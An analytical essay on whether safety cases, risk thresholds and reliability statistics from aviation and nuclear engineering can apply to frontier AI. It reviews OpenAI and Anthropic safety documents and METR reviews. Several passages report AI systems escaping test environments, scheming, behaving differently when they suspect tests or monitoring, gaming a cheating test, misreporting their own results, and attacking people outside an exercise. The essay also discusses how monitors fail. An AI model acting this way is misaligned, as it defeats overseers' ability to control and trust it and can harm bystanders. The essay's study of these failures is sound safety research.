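Papers on AI tend to start from catastrophes rather than hazards. Clymer's group defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrong goal learned by a model becomes a hazard only once someone can foresee damage on that scale, or only if the model is superintelligent and scheming. A safety engineer would call the wrong goal a hazard from the start, whether or not it led to harm.

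They recommend several ordinary tools:

- A hazard log lists every known hazard and records who must do something about it.
- Safety integrity levels set how much a safeguard must reduce a risk and how well engineers must show that it does. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have levels that look similar, but each company writes its own, while safety integrity levels usually come from an industry standard.
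- British regulators require owners to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An owner must keep adding protection until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

They offer the last of these as a way round a problem they raise themselves. If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk. The British rule does not seem to help, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the developer could never stop adding protection and release the model. Someone has to either treat extinction as a very large finite loss or set a separate limit on its probability.

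The York team also has complaints that may matter less. Clymer's group proposed turning good arguments into hard standards, which the team says conflicts with goal-setting regulation. But a regulator with a small staff might find a hard standard much easier to enforce than a different argument from every company. Another writer proposed a "national security safety case", although safety and security specialists have traditionally written separate cases.

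They also suspect that the AI version of the safety case has confused outsiders. Bowen and colleagues, who want AI companies to publish tests both with and without safeguards, described a safety case as a single document, after which "testing can stop". The Ministry of Defence, whose standard they cited, expects safety work to continue until it scraps the equipment.

### What York would write instead

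Feakins and colleagues drew a small safety case of their own. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They split this claim into branches for two dangerous events, a model pretending to share its developers' goals and a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each branch has separate claims about development, deployment and the period after deployment, and each of those claims needs evidence.

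A separate worked example shows how a developer might handle the weapons risk. The model learned about these weapons from its training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Some users will still get past the refusals, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the sycophancy that training on people's judgements tends to increase.

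This is better than a report that the model passed a weapons test. A reviewer could ask why the developer did not filter the data more thoroughly, or who accepted the remaining risk and why.

Accepting the remaining risk can be the hardest step. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which deliberative alignment cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. They say a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. Rates in ordinary use may be very different, but if a company ran a million tasks a day and its agents schemed in 1% of them, it would have 10,000 incidents a day. The risk owner would need to know how bad those incidents could be and how many the monitors would catch.

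The York example falls short of its own standards. The team says a hazard analysis should come first, but the example takes its two dangers from existing writing about AI. Its evidence comes from published research, including a 2022 forum post on how likely deceptive models are, so none of it could show that a particular system is safe. Both safeguards in the weapons example are further training of the same model, which Bloomfield and Rushby warned against relying on. The team presents the diagram as an illustration and intends to develop it. So far the team has shown what a better safety case would contain, but not that anyone can complete one for a frontier model.

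### Paper safety

Even in an industry with decades of practice, a safety case can be worthless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years.

Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that leaking fuel had most likely touched a very hot pipe on the Nimrod. The danger had been there for decades, and a careful safety case would have revealed it. But the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what everyone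 already believes.

Nancy Leveson made a more general objection in 2011. She wrote that engineers asked to argue that their system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it is not. Honest people are as prone to this confirmation bias as anyone. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis. Leveson developed a rival approach, so she is not neutral, but the Nimrod safety case is a good example of what she feared.

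The objection applies especially to AI companies, which have a lot of money at stake in the conclusion. It also suggests that Clymer's group was right to want an opponent.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. Such a case would have to show that the chance of catastrophe is very low. The company would need, among other things, to protect its models from theft by a hostile government and to rule out scheming. Greenblatt thought both would probably take longer than the companies had, and that competition would discourage them from waiting.

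In another essay that year, Greenblatt proposed that companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report estimates how dangerous the company's AI is and explains why, so its writers don't have to reach a reassuring answer. He said safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they lead people to reason poorly, and that developers should focus on gathering evidence.

Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already does this, because its writers gather evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt has criticised the AI version of the safety case and, perhaps without knowing it, repeated an old debate among assurance specialists about paper safety.

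The reply is a good answer to the claim that safety cases and evidence are alternatives. It is less convincing about bias, since the Nimrod's safety case came from the tradition it defends. It also does not address the argument about time. The fuller safety case it calls for would take longer to write than the versions it criticises, which strengthens Greenblatt's worry.

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before quitting in 2026. He said the company's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to copy the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports, but thought the underlying problem was culture rather than a missing rule.

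### OpenAI's guidelines

On 28 September 2026, after its models had broken out of their test environments, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Towards safety cases* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results.) It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

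The Chinese business journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under OpenAI's guidelines, the document for a training run should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the developer checks the training data and the graders for flaws that would reward cheating, and looks for signs that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For containment, the developer keeps attacking its own barriers to find weaknesses. It also stores records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.

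Once the team has written its case, another person looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Each of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case, and for any incident, in their performance review.

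This goes further than the York team's criticisms might suggest. The safety case is made before and during training, the stages that the AI papers of 2024 covered least. The company should have a plan to pause every affected run at once if a new weakness might invalidate the case, so the document has to stay up to date. The leader who answers for the run resembles York's risk owner. The dissenting report directly counters confirmation bias and is close to the risk case that the York team dismissed.

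How well the remedy works depends on who writes the dissent. A junior colleague whose manager wants the run to go ahead may find fewer flaws than an outsider would. The three leaders with vetoes also work for the same company and would all suffer if it fell behind a competitor. Still, letting any one of them stop the run is safer than requiring a majority to stop it. Internal oversight bodies and auditors should get enough access to check whether the case is true.

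The guidelines are weaker on hazards. They require monitors that reliably catch known types of misbehaviour, but mention no systematic search for new types and no level of risk above which training must stop. Bloomfield and Rushby would expect accidents to come from that gap. After a serious incident, researchers are supposed to rerun parts of the training to find the root cause. That could explain how the model learned to misbehave, but not why the people around it failed to notice. However, the company also promises to publish a review and any improvements to its operations.

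One requirement does extend beyond the individual model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Otherwise one misaligned model could corrupt several others without anyone noticing, including models meant to detect it.

Under the guidelines, a training run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This is good engineering because stopping a training run is safe. But someone can acknowledge an alert without resolving the problem. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected within 15 minutes that a research agent had reached the internet, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. It then took two and a half hours to stop the run. With a deadline longer than three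 minutes, the automatic pause would probably not have stopped it sooner.

### OpenAI's November account

By November the company had tightened this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and that each model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a run now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that a model's output stops within 35 seconds when someone orders a halt.

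OpenAI uses defence in depth, with four layers: alignment, containment, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. During research it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm by itself. Staff who use a model outside the research environment give it access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code. Containment is then much less effective, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and monitoring.

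This is much closer to the York team's idea of a safety case that lasts through a system's life. OpenAI treats the move to staff use as a dangerous change in its own right, which many earlier writers on AI safety cases did not. It also keeps investigating problems after release, including safeguard failures that hurt nobody.

But the November account mostly describes safeguards, and a safety case would also have to argue that they are good enough. For example, it would have to address whether the same weakness could let a model deceive both its alignment tests and its monitors. If so, four layers may protect the company little better than two. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standard. An outsider would need to see that standard, and a completed case for at least one model, to judge whether the reviews do more than produce paperwork.

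### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which Greenblatt preferred, but they have some of the structure of a safety case. The misalignment part of its *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned in ways nobody has noticed, and whether the company's safeguards would limit the harm. The seventh claim, that the company has considered enough possible threats, resembles the completeness argument that the FDA recommends for pumps.

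This format meets York's demand for explicit arguments better than most of the AI papers did, because a reader can challenge each claim separately. The third claim, for example, is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims, each of which it states less confidently. These draw on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the training methods it used on the current models, and tests of how those models behave.

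Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can together make a very strong case, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose three kinds of evidence would each fail to reveal a badly misaligned model one time in five. All three would fail together only once in 125 times if their failures were independent, but one time in five if the failures always had the same cause. One such cause could be that the model recognises tests and behaves well during them, and Anthropic lists awareness of being tested among the limitations of its argument.

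Anthropic's appeal to the record of earlier models also uncomfortably resembles the argument that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years. The problem is less serious here, because Anthropic uses that record as one reason among several and did not skip the analysis. But each new model is a new design, so the record of earlier models is less informative than the flying hours of a single aircraft type.

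Anthropic's argument covers the models' training and their use inside the company as well as their release. It considers a narrower range of hazards than York would like, since the report focuses on catastrophic risks and gives less space to the ordinary harms that a safety engineer would also list. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch mistakes, but the assessment is about Claude's own trustworthiness.

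### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The first of these reviews was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They are the closest thing frontier AI has to a regulator's assessment of a safety case.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the eight claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk rose.

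That fails the standard of a safety case, even though the conclusion may be true. A reviewer is supposed to judge whether the argument supports the claim, and these reviewers believed the claim largely for their own reasons. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on what Clymer's group calls an argument from inability, which becomes harder to sustain with each new generation of models and will eventually stop holding. They found the arguments from control and good behaviour weaker, and those would have to replace it.

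They had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version could not have known this, so a published safety case can mislead readers even if everything in it is accurate.

Anthropic also argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The criticism apparently had some effect, because METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public version and updated its review to match.

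The August report covered the same danger for newer models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, agreed that the risk had been low in mid-July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A company and a careful outsider can apparently disagree, on much the same evidence, about whether a warning threshold has been crossed.

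The timing also differs from that of a nuclear safety case. Inspectors read a reactor's case before the operator may start the reactor, whereas METR published its views on the mid-July models in October and November.

The reviewers also had less independence than a regulator. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. For the November review, METR had much more access to private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing.

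## Can AI developers show the reliability that aviation and nuclear power demand?

A safety case argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, so somebody first has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The older industries usually set a number. In civil aviation, a failure that would bring down an airliner must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the lifetime of all the aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at less than one in a billion for each hour of flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is one accident in 10,000 years of operation. Spaceflight is far more dangerous. According to the reliability engineer who wrote for MIRI, NASA's limit for a single mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, and the real failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%.

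These figures measure different things. A catastrophic failure in an airliner may kill everyone on board, whereas half the core melted at Three Mile Island without killing anyone at the plant.

### Where the numbers came from

Aviation regulators used accident records to set a limit on how often aircraft systems may fail catastrophically. Airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such system-caused accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred system failures that could be catastrophic and divided the allowance equally among them, which allows each failure once in a billion hours. The figure of a hundred was arbitrary, according to the European guidance.

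Nuclear engineers had no such record to start from. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on civilian reactors, compared nuclear power with risks people already faced. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, he recommended limiting the risk to that of routine living, about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. Designers were to aim much lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. Starr thought experts should estimate the risks and society should decide which to accept.

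In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, to publish an account of how it decides which risks are tolerable. Tolerable risk varies with the technology, so nobody can simply copy aviation's figure for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains, and that, by one judgement, the tolerable risk from self-driving cars is a hundredth of the risk from human drivers.

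### Who decides for AI

Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have decided for themselves how much risk from AI the public should bear. Governments have not agreed on a level. In the meantime, companies and some AI safety organisations have proposed their own standards, which they justify by citing a race with China and speculating about human extinction. Khlaaf and West consider these standards lower than the ones engineers developed during an actual nuclear arms race.

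They object particularly to promises without numbers. A developer may promise to show that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but unless it defines a catastrophe and states a probability, nobody can check whether it has succeeded. They also reject the idea that AI is safe enough if it does as well as an average person, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. They worry most about military use, because a model that helps choose targets can kill people when it is wrong, and because military safety standards influence civilian ones.

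Companies have mostly released general-purpose AI models without adopting any risk thresholds, so "weakened" is not quite the right word for most of this. It fits military systems better, because the US armed forces already had a safety standard that defined acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West also make the older industries look a little better than they were. Regulators produced the billion-hour figure by extrapolating from accident records and guessing at one of the inputs, not through the broad democratic deliberation that Khlaaf and West describe. Still, those industries had a public authority that wrote the number down and could refuse permission to fly.

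The complaint about missing numbers is stronger. MIRI's engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk. Anthropic's risk reports use words such as "low" and "very low", which are hard to compare with a probability of one in 10,000.

### A refinery's view of AI

The same engineer tried to make the comparison anyway, using a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity on which a refinery may plot hundreds of risks. Engineers usually round each yearly likelihood to the nearest power of ten. A well-run refinery routinely accepts, very roughly, at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a single hazard will kill one person. That is about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. Managers may tolerate a higher risk while they arrange repairs, but the worst risks can shut the plant. If a hazard could kill thousands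 in a nearby city, the refinery needs several layers of protection and a far lower likelihood.

For AI, the engineer took human extinction as the worst credible outcome. No past cases existed for estimating its likelihood, so the essay uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. A risk that large does not fit on the refinery's grid. The essay also compares it with the limit set by Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who decided to leave if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. A 5% risk is about 17,000 times that limit.

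The essay gives several reasons not to take the comparison at face value. The survey's figure covers a whole field, while a refinery's figure covers one hazard for one year. The comparison also excludes the benefits of AI and the lives of future people, whom AI might help or prevent from existing. The refinery numbers are approximate and leave out the combined effect of many small risks.

The survey is the weakest part of the argument, because the experts were giving opinions about machines that nobody had built. But the conclusion would hold even if their estimate were much too high. Spread evenly over fifty years, the 5% comes to about 1 in 1,000 per year. If the experts' estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still only just meet the refinery's limit, which is for the death of one worker.

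The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a huge investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Together they would lower a 5% risk to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, which is still well above Compton's limit.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a developer does adopt a threshold that allows its agent to do something disastrous in no more than one task in 10,000. Testing can show, up to a point, that the agent meets this threshold.

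If the agent fails each task with probability *p*, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the developer can rule out any value of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After *n* tasks without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

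A threshold of one in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the agent fails once, the requirement rises to about 47,000. If the developer retrains the model to correct that failure, the count should restart at zero, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

The next table applies this rule to the four safety integrity levels for safeguards, using the failure limits that Khlaaf and West give.

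| Requirement | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|
| Level 1: fails less than once in 10 demands | 30 tests |
| Level 2: less than once in 100 | 300 tests |
| Level 3: less than once in 1,000 | 3,000 tests |
| Level 4: less than once in 10,000 | 30,000 tests |
| Catastrophic failure in an airliner: less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

An AI company could easily run 30,000 tests, but its safeguards might not pass them. In OpenAI and Apollo Research's tests, deliberative alignment reduced scheming at least tenfold, which is enough for level 1. Level 4 requires at least a 10,000-fold reduction.

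The threshold also has to suit the scale of use. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, the developer would need more than a billion tests without a disaster to be confident of less than one disaster a year.

### Why aviation does not rely on testing alone

Engineers looked hard for a way around these numbers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA (1993), considers a flight system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait for a failure would be over a million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

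They then tried a method called reliability growth, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the rate of improvement. In one experiment, the program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. The flight system would need a failure rate of about three in a quadrillion inputs. If the program kept improving along the same curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. AI developers who patch a model after each round of red-teaming face the same difficulty, because a falling failure rate doesn't show that the remaining failures are rare enough.

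Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the dependability society wants from its most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later described the levels of dependability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

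AI developers can test far more copies of a system than the NASA engineers could. Fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten, whereas a developer with enough computing power could run a million copies of an agent at once and finish 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. At a dollar per hour for each copy, that would cost $3 billion. The developer would also need an enormous variety of realistic tasks, since repeating the same few would reveal little.

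Somebody must then decide whether each result is right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than producing the result. AI work can be difficult to check. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 explained its work so plausibly that the automatic grader's reports of cheating looked like errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. A million agents running for four months would produce far more work than people could inspect that closely.

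Aviation instead combines tests with evidence about the design and the development process, such as code reviews and records that trace each requirement to a test. Engineers also avoid designs that are hard to check. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends keeping the number of interacting components low enough that engineers can model how they fail. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, offers no guidance on predicting reliability from statistics such as the rate at which programmers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard's drafters had no confidence in the results of those methods.

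Nobody has demonstrated by testing that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers infer it from their understanding of the design, and the inference can be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the expensive analyses behind such claims are "so often wrong", and that malice is not the reason. Boeing, for example, had rated a malfunction of MCAS as less than catastrophic, so it never held the system to the billion-hour standard. The nuclear record is also worse than the American benchmark. Power reactors around the world have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five cores, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years.

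Aviation and nuclear power demand more reliability than they can prove, but they have several kinds of evidence for it. AI developers understand much less about how a trained model works than engineers in those industries understand about their own systems, so they rely more on testing the model from the outside.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that avionics requires, but questions whether the software needs to be so reliable. Something outside the software may catch an error before anyone gets hurt, and engineers can correct a fault after it first appears in service. This is reassuring for an AI agent whose mistakes are visible and reversible, but it doesn't help with failures that nobody would notice or that are too severe to correct afterwards.

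### Models that suspect a test

The 3/*n* rule also depends on the system behaving in tests as it does in use. An aircraft engine does not run differently because it is being tested, but Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly until it ended. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have given the same false result.

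AI models can recognise a test without being programmed to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

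Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects 96% of them. Out of 30,000 tests without a failure, only 1,200 then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate in those cases rises from one in 10,000 to one in 400. Running ten times as many tests would help, but if the model suspected every test, no number of tests would be enough.

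Real models are less extreme, because many misbehave even when they suspect a test. The key question is how much the suspicion changes their behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed.

peralice put Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. After the tester added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, cheating fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who used only the announced test would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment took a couple of days and the tester called it very tentative, so the exact factor means little.

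Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved the scores in the opposite direction. The gap was also largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, which suggests that some had been trying to do well on something the evaluation didn't measure.

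So test awareness does not always make a model look safer than it is, but a developer can't correct for the error without knowing its direction. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave almost no indication of whether this influence made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

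A model can also suspect a test when there isn't one. In July 2026, during one of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluations, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that in simulated replays of the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the test. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model thought nothing was real. A model that is reckless whenever it believes it's in a simulation is dangerous if that belief can be wrong.

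MIRI's engineer connects this with the old distinction in reliability work between evident and hidden failures. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover that the spare is flat until it is needed. A test that tempts a model to deceive its developers can make a failure evident. If the developers then train the model to pass that test, they may teach it to be honest, but they may also teach it to recognise such tests, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

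After carmakers rigged diesels to pass emissions tests, regulators eventually began measuring emissions on the road. OpenAI has started to do something similar by tracking the gap between evaluations and real use, as Hsu and Arnesen describe. This is an improvement for common, minor failures, but measuring the rate of catastrophes this way would mean waiting for one to happen.

### Three layers, one weakness

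Developers use several safeguards because nobody can show that a single one is good enough. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the model's answers and monitors its actions, and each of these three layers misses one dangerous request in 100. If the misses are independent, all three layers fail together on only one dangerous request in a million.

The company can establish each layer's one-in-100 figure with 300 clean tests, or 900 in all, whereas testing the three layers together for a one-in-a-million failure would take 3 million. It can run fewer tests only because it assumes that the layers' misses are independent.

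Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a common cause, such as a request in a language that none of the three learned well. That cause defeats all three layers one time in 1,000, which is a tenth of one in 100. The other misses add less than one in a million. The system's real failure rate is therefore about a thousand times higher than the one in a million the company believes it to be. Adding a fourth and a fifth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

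Reliability engineers call that shared tenth the beta factor and routinely allow for it when they calculate how well redundant equipment will work. They learned to be especially careful with software. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran a million tests on them. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, presumably because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability that aircraft need. Bloomfield and Rushby still think that a different second component probably makes a system considerably safer, but they don't think anyone can say by how much.

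### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied this reasoning to AI alignment, and as far as they knew were the first to do so in any detail. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't use it.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
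- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

Then they reasoned through each of the 49 combinations, drawing on published research. The last column below shows how many conditions they marked as a problem in their summary.

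| Technique | Basic idea | Problem conditions, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
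| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person breaks hard tasks into easy ones for weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger AI | 2 |

The techniques in the first three rows are the cheapest and fit most easily into companies' existing training methods. They also share five problem conditions, so combining them adds much less protection than the number of layers suggests. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer problems in theory, but both would be expensive, and a company that adopted either might fall behind its competitors. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the only condition that clearly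 threatens both is dangerous generalisation. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two are compatible.

The counts are less precise than they look. In the body of the paper, Dung and Mai say that iterated amplification may also be prone to deception and collusion, which would raise its count from 2 to 4. They also describe extreme capability as a problem for Scientist AI, although their summary marks it as unclear. They call the analysis exploratory, and it gives no probabilities, so it can't provide a beta factor. Two techniques that share five weaknesses might fail together less often than two that share only one, if those five rarely matter.

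More importantly, Dung and Mai concentrated on techniques that shape the model itself and left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls. OpenAI, for instance, relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research. Dung and Mai regard such measures as promising because they work so differently from techniques that shape the model. Containment works regardless of how well a model generalises, but monitoring relies more on the model's cooperation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

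Foom, a science journalism website, concluded from the paper that the techniques AI companies apply do not meet the principle of defence in depth, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all say they intend to follow it. That conclusion goes further than the paper's analysis, which covers some techniques no leading company relies on and omits some that they all use. A summary of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum attracted no comments. Dung told Foom it was surprising and concerning that this work had fallen to a philosopher and a machine-learning researcher. The concern is fair, because a reliability engineer would routinely have asked about common causes of failure.

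A company could partly measure how often its safeguards fail together without understanding how the model works internally. It could collect 1,000 dangerous requests that got past the model's trained refusals and see how many also get past the monitor. If the monitor normally misses one in 100 and the two safeguards fail independently, about 10 will get through. If a tenth of the refusal failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor, about 110 will. The test would be cheap, but it could only reveal shared causes that somebody had thought to cover in the requests, so the company would still need a good hazard analysis first.

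## Is frontier AI too different for this expertise to transfer?

Joshua Achiam and Steven Byrnes have taken opposite sides on this question. Achiam, of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that the AI field would succeed if it adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. He counted himself among the people worried about existential risk, but thought their wholesale rejection of those practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022, partly in a conversation with Byrnes, he said the most important task was to write a specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages on how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable.

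Achiam also tried the practices himself when he co-wrote the Codex hazard analysis with four others. He later led OpenAI's mission alignment team. The company disbanded that team in early 2026 and made him its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he had left the company by August.

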